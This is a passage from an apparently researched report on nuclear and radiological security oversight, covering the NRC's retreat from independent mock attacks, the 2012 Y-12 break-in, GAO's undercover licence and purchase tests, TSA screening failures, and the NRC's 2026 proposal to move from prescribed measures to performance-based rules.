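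Critics worry mainly about independence. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Lyman calls the planned exercises a "stage-managed event" and compares them to professional wrestling. The industry had also proposed to run its own exercises after the 1998 dispute, while the NRC watched. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who had led the evaluations, filed a second formal dissent. He called the plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". By Lyman's account, the NRC was about to adopt it anyway when the attacks of September 2001 made any weakening of security unpopular. Congress then wrote the NRC's exercises into law.

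Lyman argues that the 2026 decision breaks that law. Section 170D requires the NRC to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", but only "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate", which gives the agency a good deal of discretion. The law also says that the Commission "shall conduct" the security evaluations, which must include mock attacks. The NRC could argue that watching an owner's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. King's paper records that the NRC's lawyers had no objection to it, but the paper did not propose the move to observation, so their approval doesn't settle this point.

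The NRC's own account of its safeguards gives the critics their best evidence. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest: attackers independent of the plant, standard laser equipment that the NRC provides, and attacks that the NRC writes. It states that none applies when the NRC observes an exercise that the licensee runs. The first change has already weakened the third protection, and all three would end after 2028 unless the agency replaces them. Groom has promised that the NRC will still pick the target. The commissioners' decision, which Safford issued as the NRC's secretary, doesn't say who will pick it after 2028.

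The new procedure took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the NRC's *Baseline Security Inspection Program Revisions* (2026), and Lyman was still criticizing the decision in September. By June 2028, the staff must give the commissioners a plan for the move to observation. One known difficulty is equipment. When the staff looked into letting plants use their own laser equipment, they found that its safety and capability were not standardized enough, and in 2018 the industry said it preferred to keep using the NRC's.

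## What did the 2012 break-in at Y-12 show?

On 28 July 2012, three protesters broke into the Energy Department's Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The guards did not have the advance notice they get before a force-on-force exercise, and they responded badly. Y-12 processes and stores highly enriched uranium, and its planned security spending that year was about $150 million. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, called the plant the department's Fort Knox.

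### The night of 28 July

Megan Rice was an 82-year-old nun, and Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed were army veterans aged 63 and 57. Two official accounts describe most of the sequence of events. The DOE Office of Inspector General wrote its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) within five weeks of the break-in, and *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015) is the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case.

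1. In the dark, the three cut through a boundary fence, which had no sensors.
2. They cut the first of three inner fences around the building that stores the uranium. The guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.
3. While the protesters were cutting the next fence, an officer inside the building searched for the cause with a camera. The camera showed them, but the officer didn't notice. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
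4. At the building, the protesters painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and struck a corner of the wall with small hammers. Guards inside assumed that the hammering was maintenance work.
5. An officer drove up and stayed in the vehicle to answer a supervisor's phone call. He noticed the protesters only when they walked over to surrender. They offered him bread and read him a statement. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.
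6. A supervisor arrived and took control. Commanders then locked down the area, sent out tactical teams and searched for other intruders.

Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told Congress that guards should have arrived within one or two minutes of the first sensor alarm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) contains his testimony, from a hearing that September. The actual response time is secret. A news report, *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, put it at hours, but outsiders can't check that figure.

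### Alarms that nobody believed

The sensors themselves mostly worked. The failures came afterwards, when people had to interpret the alarms and act on them.

| Function | What went wrong that night | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Little, since alarms sounded early | A feature of one device, which would probably have exposed the protesters sooner, had stopped working, and nobody knew when |
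| Assessment | Officers didn't find out what had set off the alarms | False alarms were common, a fixed camera covering the spot had been out of service for about six months, and officers misunderstood which cameras they could rely on |
| Communication | Supervisors sent officers by mobile phone instead of the encrypted radio, and guards mistook the protesters for workers | Officers began their shifts without knowing which equipment was broken, and said maintenance crews often turned up at night unannounced |
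| Response | The first officer came late and didn't secure the scene | The site had cut patrols, and one senior official thought that the guards had grown complacent |

The inspector general's staff could not settle one of these points. Plant managers insisted that night work needed approval and that the guards' employer took part in the approval process.

Friedman told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that squirrels and other animals caused a huge number of false alarms, and that guards had become somewhat numb to them. If a site had 50 false alarms a day and one real intruder every 20 years, it would have 365,000 false alarms for every real one, and an officer who assumed that an alarm was false would almost always be right.

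A pattern of alarms is much better evidence of an intrusion than a single alarm. If three neighbouring sensors each gave ten false alarms a day at random, they would go off in order from the outermost to the innermost, each within two minutes of the last, only about once every year and a half. Wind could trip several together more often than that, but a site can still require guards to treat such a sequence as a real intrusion. Y-12's guards received several alarms and treated them as routine.

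### Why nobody had fixed the cameras

Managers at Y-12 knew about the broken equipment, but they rated cameras as "security significant" instead of critical, so repairs could wait. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras as critical, and the Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 covered the gaps with what it called compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off near a dead camera. This works if outages are rare and short. With many outages and many false alarms, the method depends on officers repeatedly going to check alarms that turn out to be false.

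An $85 million security upgrade made the repair backlog worse because managers moved maintenance workers from repairs to installing it. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), a trade-press account of the department's inspection report, adds that headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when Y-12 had asked for more.

One company ran the plant and maintained its cameras and sensors, and another supplied the guards who relied on them. According to Nextgov's *Energy Officials Are Divided Over Nuclear Agency's Future* (2013), Representative Rogers said the guard company had told lower-level managers about the deficiencies, but the information did not reach higher-level managers.

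Federal officials at the site also knew, but they told investigators that they could no longer intervene as long as the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. This was their reading of reforms by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants. From 2009, NNSA gave contractors more freedom to make security decisions and relied more on their inspections of themselves. The reforms had a reasonable motive. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), NNSA's budget for physical security had risen from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008, and critics complained of burdensome rules.

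The reforms can't be the whole explanation, because other sites had them too. Los Alamos rejected 5 of the 24 recommendations from a cost-cutting review, partly because those five would probably have increased risk. Some federal offices kept doing their own inspections. A review after the break-in found that the problems were concentrated at Y-12.

### What earlier assessments had said

Before the July 2012 break-in, Y-12 had excellent ratings, and senior officials considered it one of the best sites in the weapons complex. The contractors rated themselves highly, federal managers on the site passed those ratings on in quarterly reports, and headquarters based its own high ratings on the reports. So all three levels of approval rested largely on the contractors' self-assessment.

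There had been warnings before the break-in. Secret 2010 reports described broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards, according to a newspaper account that a member of Congress quoted at the September hearing. In March 2012, federal officials watched a contractor's inspection at Y-12 and judged its sensor tests inadequate, but other federal officials decided this was not a vulnerability.

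Independent inspections might have pushed the site to fix its faults, but the Energy Department's inspectors scaled them back between 2010 and 2012. Full inspections usually included force-on-force exercises. The inspectors also issued far fewer formal findings, each of which would have required the site to write a plan for fixing the fault. Earlier exercises were of little help either, because a leak had spoiled the best-known test at Y-12 in 2003.

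Self-assessment had failed in the same way before. In 2008, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory passed itself on physical security, and the federal managers there agreed. When independent inspectors tested the laboratory, they gave its guards the lowest possible rating.

### Why a model would have missed it

In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the department's inspectors reviewed Y-12's alarm system and found that it gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this, noting only that the review had covered the alarms and not all of the site's security. The figure was accurate for the sensors, but a path calculation that used it as the probability of detection would have been badly wrong, because detection also depends on the operator.

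A hypothetical site where intruders pass three sensors in a row shows the size of the error. Each sensor responds 95 percent of the time, and the signal gets through 99 percent of the time.

| How often the operator judges a real alarm correctly | Chance that guards learn of the intruders |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.996 |
| 20 percent, with a fresh judgement each time | 0.46 |
| 20 percent, with all three alarms believed or none | 0.20 |

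The sensors are identical in every row, so testing them would not reveal the difference between rows. The last row probably best matches a site where one tired officer with a dead camera handles every alarm from a stretch of fence.

Better inputs would have corrected the model, but Y-12 wasn't collecting them. GAO found that the contractor's monitoring system, which NNSA had certified, did not track false alarms or repair times until after the break-in. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the outages. A path program could have done this by rerunning the calculation with that day's faults.

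A live exercise might not have found the problem either, because it is announced in advance. It would probably have measured something like the first row of the table, while an intruder on an ordinary night would meet something like the last. Small unannounced tests, such as tripping a sensor at four in the morning and timing the officer's response, would better measure everyday performance.

### Would armed attackers have reached the uranium?

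The break-in is strong evidence that routine performance had decayed. If the guards had had a 0.996 chance of learning about intruders in time, they would have failed only about once in 280 attempts. A failure on a single attempt makes that figure very hard to believe, and investigators found the reasons for the failure. The department's inspectors called the event "a fundamental failure of the security system".

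The break-in is much weaker evidence that terrorists could have stolen the uranium. The protesters reached the outside of the building and did about $8,000 of damage, but Poneman testified that many more layers of security lay between the fences and the uranium. Guards who ignored the sound of a hammer would probably have responded to explosives or gunfire, and the break-in did not show how well they would have fought.

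But the alarms sounded before anyone could know whether the intruders had weapons, so an armed team would have had much the same head start. In path-calculation terms, the site had lost the benefit of its outermost alarms, and the guards would have had to stop the attack within the delay the building itself provided. Whether that was enough depends on secret figures, so the public evidence doesn't settle it. At the hearing, Representative Joe Barton asked Rice, who was in the audience, to stand, and thanked her for exposing the weakness. He said "the Lord only knows what could have happened" if she had been a terrorist.

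The result doesn't extend to the rest of the weapons complex either. The review of other sites with large stocks of weapons-usable material concluded that their security was adequate against a terrorist attack and that a break-in like the one at Y-12 was unlikely at NNSA's sites.

### Contractors, officials and oversight

The plant shut down for 15 days. Its manager and chief operating officer retired 12 days after the break-in, and the contractors removed other executives and the leaders of the guard force. NNSA reassigned its security chief. It also addressed the split in responsibility by ending the separate guard contract and putting the guards under the company that ran the plant. It later chose a new company to run the plant, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a second hearing.

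Workers repaired the cameras, and managers reclassified them as critical within a day. One repaired camera failed again within days. Planned cuts to the guard force, of 55 to 70 people depending on the account, did not go ahead.

The habits that contributed to the break-in were slower to change. On 29 August, the date of Friedman's report, an inspector found a copy of the guards' written test in a patrol vehicle, revealing that the test had leaked during the follow-up inspection. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, the email that circulated the test included no instruction to protect it.

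An NNSA task force under Brigadier General Sandra Finan concluded that the agency's way of assessing security was biased against criticism. NNSA then planned three levels of assessment, by the contractor, by its own headquarters and by the department's independent inspectors. The department also ordered tests with little or no notice. But GAO reported in 2014 that NNSA had started its headquarters inspections and then dropped them. NNSA had also reorganized its security office twice without writing the long-term plan that its task force had asked for, and some of its officials called the period "chaotic". In February 2016, Schneidmiller reported in *NNSA Still Hasn’t Finished Physical Security Plan* that the agency had yet to complete the security equipment plan that Congress required.

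Representative Diana DeGette had described this cycle at the second hearing. After each incident, she said, the agency responds aggressively, time passes, the laboratories complain about paperwork, and officials relax the rules until the next incident. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the House passed a bill that would have reduced the Energy Department's authority over NNSA.

### The criminal case

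Prosecutors first charged the three with trespassing and damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts in 2013. The judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months each and Rice to 35.

In May 2015 the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had to prove the defendants meant to impair the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself, or knew their actions were practically certain to do so. Y-12 houses no nuclear weapons, and the government had not claimed that the 15-day shutdown affected the arsenal. Judge Boggs dissented, arguing that the defendants had said they wanted to stop the work at Y-12, so a reasonable jury could find the necessary intent however slim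 their chances of success were.

The court upheld the convictions for damaging property but threw out the sentences, because new sentences would probably be shorter than the time the three had already served. They left prison that month.

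## What do undercover tests find?

The guards at Y-12 had no warning when they met the protesters on an ordinary night. A covert test deliberately recreates that situation. The staff don't know they are being tested, so they do what they usually do, which an announced exercise can't show.

American investigators have run many such tests, and the best-documented ones concern purchases of radioactive material and screening at airports.

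### Buying radioactive material under a false name

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and industry uses it to find flaws in welds. A thief could not make a nuclear bomb from it, but could make a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NRC licenses users in some states, and state agencies license them in the others. An international scale ranks quantities by danger. Category 3 begins at the amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times.

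GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the most recent of three tests in which its investigators posed as customers.

| Report | Design | Result | NRC's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two companies that existed only on paper applied for licences, one to the NRC and one to a state | The NRC issued a licence in four weeks. The investigators altered it, and two suppliers agreed to sell them a category 3 quantity in total. They withdrew the state application when the examiner asked to visit | Suspended licensing the day it heard, and issued stricter guidance 11 days later |
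| 2016 | Three invented companies with empty rented premises applied to the NRC and two states | Two regulators refused. One state issued a licence, and two suppliers agreed to sell a category 2 quantity in total | Letters to the states, training and working groups |
| 2022 | Invented companies showed forged licences to two sellers | Both sold and shipped category 3 quantities | Agreed that sellers should check licences with regulators, but declined to order it at once |

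The NRC's guidance in 2007 listed 12 checks on a new applicant, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if nothing looked suspicious. The state was stricter, and its examiners had long visited every new applicant and interviewed the managers. The investigators had no office to show them. After the test, the NRC stopped presuming that applicants were honest, and from 2008 it told its regional offices to visit every applicant they didn't know. The states had to do the same in 2009.

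The 2016 test checked whether that repair worked. The investigators set up their companies to fail the visit and did nothing to make the premises look like a working business. One regulator asked for business documents that the company didn't have and then couldn't confirm its safety officer's work history. Another wanted to see the safety equipment in place before granting a licence. The third accepted promises and handed over a licence at the end of the visit.

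Anyone who relied on routine reviews would have expected the opposite result. According to GAO, the agency that issued the licence had satisfactory marks in every area at its last review, while one of those that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. A single visit to each agency can't prove that the reviewers ranked them wrongly, since a careful office can sometimes be careless.

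In 2022 the investigators went directly to sellers instead of regulators. The NRC required sellers to confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator for categories 1 and 2 but not for category 3, so a seller could supply an impostor with category 3 material without breaking the rules.

### Getting weapons past airport screeners

In 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one test, the tester set off a metal detector, and screeners then patted him down but missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, lost the job.

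If the 70 tests were a fair sample of such attempts, the screeners' true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 percent, and even 12 percent would be poor.

That September, the department's inspector general, John Roth, publicly called the results of tests at eight airports "disappointing and troubling". The Washington Times (2015) reports that the investigators blamed technology, human error and TSA's procedures. CNN had described the 70 tests as covering dozens of airports, so these may be different tests.

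The figures become public mostly through leaks. The DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG) discusses its covert tests publicly only in general terms because the results are classified or sensitive. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites a source who told ABC News that screeners failed about 80 percent of the time in a further round. A fall from 96 to 80 percent would be real progress if both rounds were equally large and equally hard, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

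### What a handful of tests can measure

How much a small sample matters depends on what went wrong. The 2022 purchases exposed a gap in a rule, and two sales were enough to show it. The 2016 failure came from one official's judgement. One failure in three tries is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, so the result is almost no help in estimating how often officials make this mistake.

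Even that range assumes a random sample, and the investigators did not pick their states at random. In 2016 they chose states that issued many licences of the kind they wanted, one of which also had a history of weak regulation. In 2007 they chose two states close to Washington. These were sensible choices for finding faults, but they don't support an estimate for the whole country.

An impostor may not need an estimate for the whole country because they can choose where to apply, much as an intruder looks for the weakest path. If a third of offices would issue a licence to a sham company, an impostor who applied to five would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one licence, unless the first refusals put the other offices on alert.

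A covert test usually covers one control, but a real attack has to get past several. Suppose a plot has to survive two other chances of discovery, each 30 percent likely to expose it, and then a checkpoint that catches 4 percent of weapons. If the three are independent, the chance of stopping the plot is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.96, or 53 percent. A checkpoint that caught half of all weapons would raise that to 76 percent. So 67 failures in 70 tests mean that the checkpoint was adding very little, but not that 96 percent of real attacks would succeed.

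The testers may also differ from real attackers. They are calm because they would face no consequences if arrested, and the airport teams test the same agency repeatedly. GAO's investigators also stopped before they had to store or transport the material or build anything from it, and a real plotter could be caught at any of those stages.

### Legal and safety limits

The people who run these tests must avoid creating the danger they are looking for. In 2007 the investigators stopped short of buying any material, partly because they had nowhere safe to keep it. In 2022 they placed orders but refused each delivery after checking the package, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the seller.

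These precautions ruled out a test of whether customs officers would catch a false licence on imported material. The investigators approached sellers on four continents. Some referred them to American subsidiaries, whose goods would never have passed through customs. Others would not use the shipper that the investigators had vetted. The investigators gave up without finding out how well customs would have done.

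One foreign seller nearly completed a sale, then checked the licence with the state that had supposedly issued it. The state called the FBI, which contacted the investigators. No American rule required the seller to check, and it lost the sale by doing so. This counts in the system's favour but isn't reflected in the headline result. It also shows how easily a covert test can turn into a real investigation, which takes police time and could put a tester at risk.

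The risk is far greater with armed guards. A guard who believes an attack is real may shoot to kill, and a mock attacker cannot safely prove in the first few seconds that it isn't. Replacing the guards' ammunition with blanks would alert them to the test and leave the site undefended if real attackers arrived. Force-on-force exercises are therefore announced in advance, and a second set of guards protects the site during them.

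Covert tests can still cover much of what happens before a fight, such as whether a guard searches a bag properly or goes to look when an alarm sounds. In a path calculation, they can help measure detection and the start of the response, and therefore P_I, but they can't measure P_N, the chance that the guards win the fight.

### Did anyone repair the faults?

The NRC acted fastest when the remedy was a change to its own procedures. GAO lists all three of its 2007 recommendations as implemented. One asked the NRC to look for ways to prevent licence counterfeiting, and the action listed for it is the stricter guidance on visiting applicants. Visits make it harder to get a genuine licence, but they don't stop anyone from using a forged one, as investigators did in 2022. GAO later concluded that the NRC had not properly implemented one of the three recommendations, but did not say which.

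The same thing happened after 2016. The NRC updated its guidance on visits in 2019, and GAO accepted this as meeting one recommendation. Two others, which would place new duties on sellers, users and state agencies, are still open. One is to record category 3 material and licences in the national databases, and the other is to make sellers check each buyer's licence with the regulator.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) traces what happened to both proposals. The NRC's staff advised against them in 2017. In December 2021 the commissioners overruled the staff on licence checks and asked for a rule, and they received a draft a year later. In March 2024 they split two to two on the draft, with the fifth seat vacant, so it failed. A proposal to track category 3 material had also failed on a two-to-two vote in 2009.

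The NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it on radioactive material since 2012, while three other federal bodies had fully implemented 21 of the 22 addressed to them. These figures cover all of GAO's work on the subject, not only its undercover tests, and some recommendations may have been harder to carry out than others. Still, the difference suggests that the NRC's record has more to do with its view of the risk than with the quality of GAO's advice.

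The NRC has consistently defended that view. After the second test, it called its licensing rules adequate for the risks in *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. In 2022 it objected that GAO had considered the consequences of a dirty bomb but not its likelihood. The NRC bases its security rules on the deaths and severe injuries that radiation would cause, and a dirty bomb would probably cause few. Most of the harm would be the cost of cleaning up and abandoning buildings. In 2019 an accidental leak of a smaller, category 4 quantity of radioactive material at a University of Washington building in Seattle cost $156 million.

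Using the NRC's own figures, GAO estimates that adding category 3 material and licences to the databases would cost about $27 million over ten years. Sandia estimates that one dirty bomb would cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. On those numbers, the measure would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack in those ten years by about 0.1 percentage points. The NRC did not make this comparison because its analysis did not quantify the benefits. Nobody knows whether the measure would lower the chance by that much. Covert tests can't settle the question, because they show that a buyer with a forged licence can succeed but not how many people will try.

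The NRC has made little progress since the vote. According to GAO, by March 2026 the agency had taken no further action on licence checks and had postponed work on features that make licences harder to forge. It expects to finish testing those features in early 2027. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), published in June, found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations on GAO's priority list from May 2025.

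Airport screening had a similar problem despite far more spending. In 2014, a follow-up review by Roth's office found that TSA's screening of checked baggage had not improved since 2009, although the government had invested more than $550 million in the meantime. Roth (2015) told Congress that TSA also had no process for finding out why its equipment failed a test. Without one, TSA could learn from new tests that screening was still failing, but not whether to replace the machines, retrain the staff or rewrite the procedures.

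## Should security rules prescribe measures or demand results?

A prescriptive rule lists required measures, and a seller can follow one exactly and still hand radioactive material to an impostor. In 2022, GAO investigators used forged licences to fool sellers who had broken no rule. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as supplying only buyers with a genuine licence, and lets the seller decide how to achieve it.

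The NRC's current security rule for power reactors includes both prescribed measures and required results. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of the prescriptive parts, which makes the two approaches easy to compare.

| Subject | Current prescriptive requirement | Proposed result |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | Enough to carry out the site's strategy against the design basis threat |
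| Lighting | 0.2 foot-candle (about 2 lux, dimmer than most lit streets) | Detect intruders and assess alarms at all times, by any suitable technology |
| Ground beside the barriers | Keep a clear strip | Detect anyone who gets through, or tries to |
| On-the-job training | 40 hours | Guards who can carry out their duties |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | As often as the risks warrant |

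Many of the old details would survive in guidance, as suggestions that a plant may ignore.

### How real regimes mix the two

The current rule dates from March 2009. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tightened security through orders to its licensees. In 2006 it proposed to turn those orders into general requirements and to add what Congress had demanded in 2005. The resulting rule sets a performance objective, which is to protect the plant against the design basis threat, followed by a long list of required measures.

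The minimum of ten responders shows how the two parts work together. A plant must have 14 responders if its analysis calls for 14, but it can't have fewer than ten even if its analysis calls for only seven. The minimum limits the damage if the analysis is wrong, and the analysis is used to identify sites where ten would be too few. In a 2006 draft, NRC staff said the agency would judge whether a plant had enough responders through yearly exercises and through exercises every three years that the Commission observed.

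The IAEA's recommendations to governments also mix the two approaches. The current version, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011), asks each state to base its requirements on an assessment of the threat, which is a performance approach. But it also sorts nuclear material into categories by type and quantity and recommends particular measures for each. For the most sensitive material, these include a permanently staffed alarm station, the two-person rule, and yearly performance tests that can include force-on-force exercises. The recommendations are not binding by themselves, so countries differ in how they combine the two approaches.

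Britain has gone further towards demanding results. In 2017 its Office for Nuclear Regulation adopted Security Assessment Principles that describe the outcomes a site should achieve. The operator writes a security plan and argues that it achieves them, and inspectors judge the argument. The operator still can't choose everything, because the armed response at many civil sites comes from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a dedicated police force, so the state largely decides who will fight the attackers.

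### The case for prescribing measures

An inspector with a light meter can check in a minute whether a site is lit to 0.2 foot-candle, and two inspectors will get the same answer. Checking that the site can detect intruders at all times is much harder, because someone would have to repeat a long series of sensor trials in fog, in rain and at night.

A written measure is also easier to enforce. In the 1990s the NRC could penalize a plant for having too few guards, but not for losing a mock attack.

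The strongest argument for prescribed measures is that they still bind a site when testing lapses. A fixed repair deadline like Pantex's would have been a crude rule for Y-12's broken cameras, but it would have worked without anyone measuring the whole system.

A performance rule also covers only the attacker it specifies, so a plant that must defeat the design basis threat need do nothing about drones if that threat does not include them. The result depends on the calculation too. The way an analyst treats the guards' response time can determine whether the probability of interruption (P_I) comes out acceptable or close to zero, so an owner who wanted to pass could choose the more favorable treatment.

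### The case for demanding results

The same measure can protect one site much better than another. Suppose two plants each have ten armed responders and face seven attackers. One plant is compact, so all ten responders reach the fight together. The other is spread out, so six arrive in time and four arrive after the fight is over. In the simple Markov model of a fight, the first plant's guards win 90 percent of the time and the second's win 32 percent. Both plants comply with a rule that requires ten responders, and only a test or calculation of the result would show the difference in protection.

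A list of measures can also miss weaknesses in how they work together. An inspector can approve a strong fence, a good camera and a solid door one by one without noticing that every alarm comes too late for guards to stop an intruder. GAO auditors made a similar complaint in 1973.

Fixed measures go out of date too. The lighting requirement is based on a person watching a camera picture, and the NRC argues that newer equipment detects intruders at longer range and more reliably than an observer can with 0.2 foot-candle of lighting. The current rule also has provisions for reactors that burn mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, but they have never applied to any plant.

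When a reactor closes and its owner moves the spent fuel into dry casks, there is no longer a reactor to sabotage, but the reactor security rule still applies and the owner has to ask for exemptions one at a time. The proposal would let such owners use the lighter rule for separately licensed fuel stores. They would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat, so the change would lower the required result as well as give them more choice in how to achieve it.

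Supporters of performance rules usually attach a condition. In *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, a comment on a separate proposal about radioactive materials, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, supports dropping a prescribed maintenance and testing programme provided the underlying performance objectives stay in place.

### The proposal of June 2026

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). The proposal would replace prescribed measures with required results and make several checks less frequent.

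| Requirement at power stations | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Audits of the owner's staff-vetting programme | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors' vetting programmes | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Supervisor's yearly review of each person with unescorted access | Everyone | Only people whose supervisor sees too little of them to judge |

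Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC's reasons for the change are that full exercises take more resources than any other part of the training and that established plants have consistently shown that their guards keep their skills. But a guard who joined just after an exercise could work for nearly three years before taking part in one.

The proposal also changes the standard of proof for security from "high assurance" that the protection works to "reasonable assurance", the phrase the NRC uses for reactor safety. The agency says this changes nothing, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases are functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim at zero risk. The discussion of the change doesn't give a number for either phrase, so outsiders can't check whether they are equivalent. The standard matters more under performance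 rules. A regulator can check a requirement for ten responders by counting them, but how much testing it takes to show that seven would be enough depends on how sure the regulator wants to be.

The proposal would tighten security rules for fixed sites with moderately sensitive material such as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Some new reactor designs need this fuel, which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. The current rules for these sites date from 1979. After 2001 the NRC ordered stronger security at fuel plants with more sensitive and less sensitive material, but it wrote no equivalent measures for this middle category. The proposal would require prompt detection of a theft, measures to delay it, and a plan for when security equipment breaks down. UCS, which opposes most of the package, calls this a bright spot. The new requirements are largely performance-based, so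 performance-based rules need not mean weaker security.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, including changes to drug testing, would save a net $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. That is $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for industry. Spread over the 55 sites that the NRC tested in its last full cycle, it is less than $1 million a site each year. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, who would cost $750,000 a year at an assumed $150,000 each. The estimate therefore equals roughly one post per site, which suggests that the NRC does not expect the big existing plants to dismiss most of their guards. Ten posts would cost $7.5 million a year, so an owner that did replace its guards with police would save far more than the average.

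The NRC had planned to publish a final rule on 23 November 2026 but seems not to have done so by early December. As proposed, the rule would take effect 30 days after publication and give licensees 180 days to comply.

### Relying on the police

The most disputed change would let plants rely partly or solely on police or other outside armed responders. The NRC had been considering the idea for some time. Its *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) proposed performance-based alternatives for new designs. A formal dissent by NRC staff objected that the alternatives offered "a regulatory pathway for circumventing regulatory requirements" and relied on human actions where they should have relied on the plant's design. The NRC's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (January 2025) proposed to let any power reactor count police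 help in its plans, using a time limit worked out for each site.

The principle of timely detection shows when this could work. Suppose that police take 20 minutes on average to arrive in strength, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. For them to arrive in time after 95 percent of alarms, the attackers must have about 30 minutes of work left when the alarm sounds, or more if their own pace varies. In the 1978 saboteur example, the earliest alarm left 7.6 minutes, so P_I would be close to zero. A small reactor buried behind thick concrete might delay attackers for half an hour, but few plants built before anyone designed for security could add that much delay cheaply.

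Police who arrive in time must also defeat the attackers. Lyman argues in the UCS statement that other duties could delay local officers, and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. His objection is strongest for a rural department with a handful of officers on shift. It would matter less where a specialist force had trained on the site. Britain comes closer to that arrangement, but it stations its nuclear police at the plants. The Breakthrough Institute, which generally favours lighter rules, has a related concern about radioactive materials. It argues that plans based on agreements between one licensee and its local police do not match how an incident would unfold.

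The NRC has kept one safeguard. An owner who wanted to rely solely on outside responders would need the Commission's approval first.

### The Energy Department's orders

The Energy Department regulates its own sites through internal orders, and it has also been cutting requirements. In January 2026, NPR obtained more than a dozen new orders and reported that the department had rewritten its requirements for the experimental reactors it authorizes, removing hundreds of pages on security. The department had shared the new orders with the reactor companies but had not published them. NPR's report did not cover weapons plants such as Y-12.

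Shorter orders may suit a small test reactor better than orders written for bomb material. But when a regulator drops detailed measures, the public needs to know what result it now requires instead, and people can't find that out if the orders are unpublished. The change could also matter outside the department. According to gHale, a rule that the NRC made final in October 2026 lets companies applying for commercial licences use analyses and test data from the government's reactor demonstrations. The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

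### Fewer tests of the result

Performance rules need more testing than prescriptive ones, because regulators must test whether security works instead of checking a list of required measures. Yet the NRC is moving towards performance rules while cutting back its own mock attacks, which are due to end after 2028. Lyman adds that the NRC has passed some inspection duties to resident inspectors, who are based at the plants and have no specialist security training, and has abolished the office it set up after 2001 to oversee security.

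In the earlier example, a plant has one serious weakness, and each NRC exercise has a 40 percent chance of exposing it. Two exercises every three years would expose the weakness about 3.2 years after it appears, on average, compared with six years for one exercise every three years. The owner's yearly exercises should shorten both times, but only if the owner is willing to choose attacks that its guards might fail to stop.

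The gap would be widest at existing plants. The NRC would review a new applicant's security plan before approving it, but if an existing plant replaced a prescribed measure with its own, the agency would check the substitute through inspection. A plant could therefore run with an inadequate substitute until an inspector noticed, and the NRC will spend fewer hours on inspections.

The NRC defends the relaxations by citing mature training programmes, guards who have repeatedly shown their skills, and owners who must correct the faults they find. The guards' record is good, but they built it while they faced a mock attack every year and the NRC ran two per cycle. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform after a few years of less practice. New reactors have no record, and the agency asked the public whether they should get the same relaxations.

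The two trends would fit together better if the relaxations depended on the tests. A plant could drop a prescribed measure once an independent test had shown that its replacement worked, and would have to restore the measure if the tests stopped. For plants already running, the closest the proposal comes to this is the police option, which requires the Commission's advance approval if no armed responders would remain on site.

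## Can attack paths and timelines be used to assess AI misuse?

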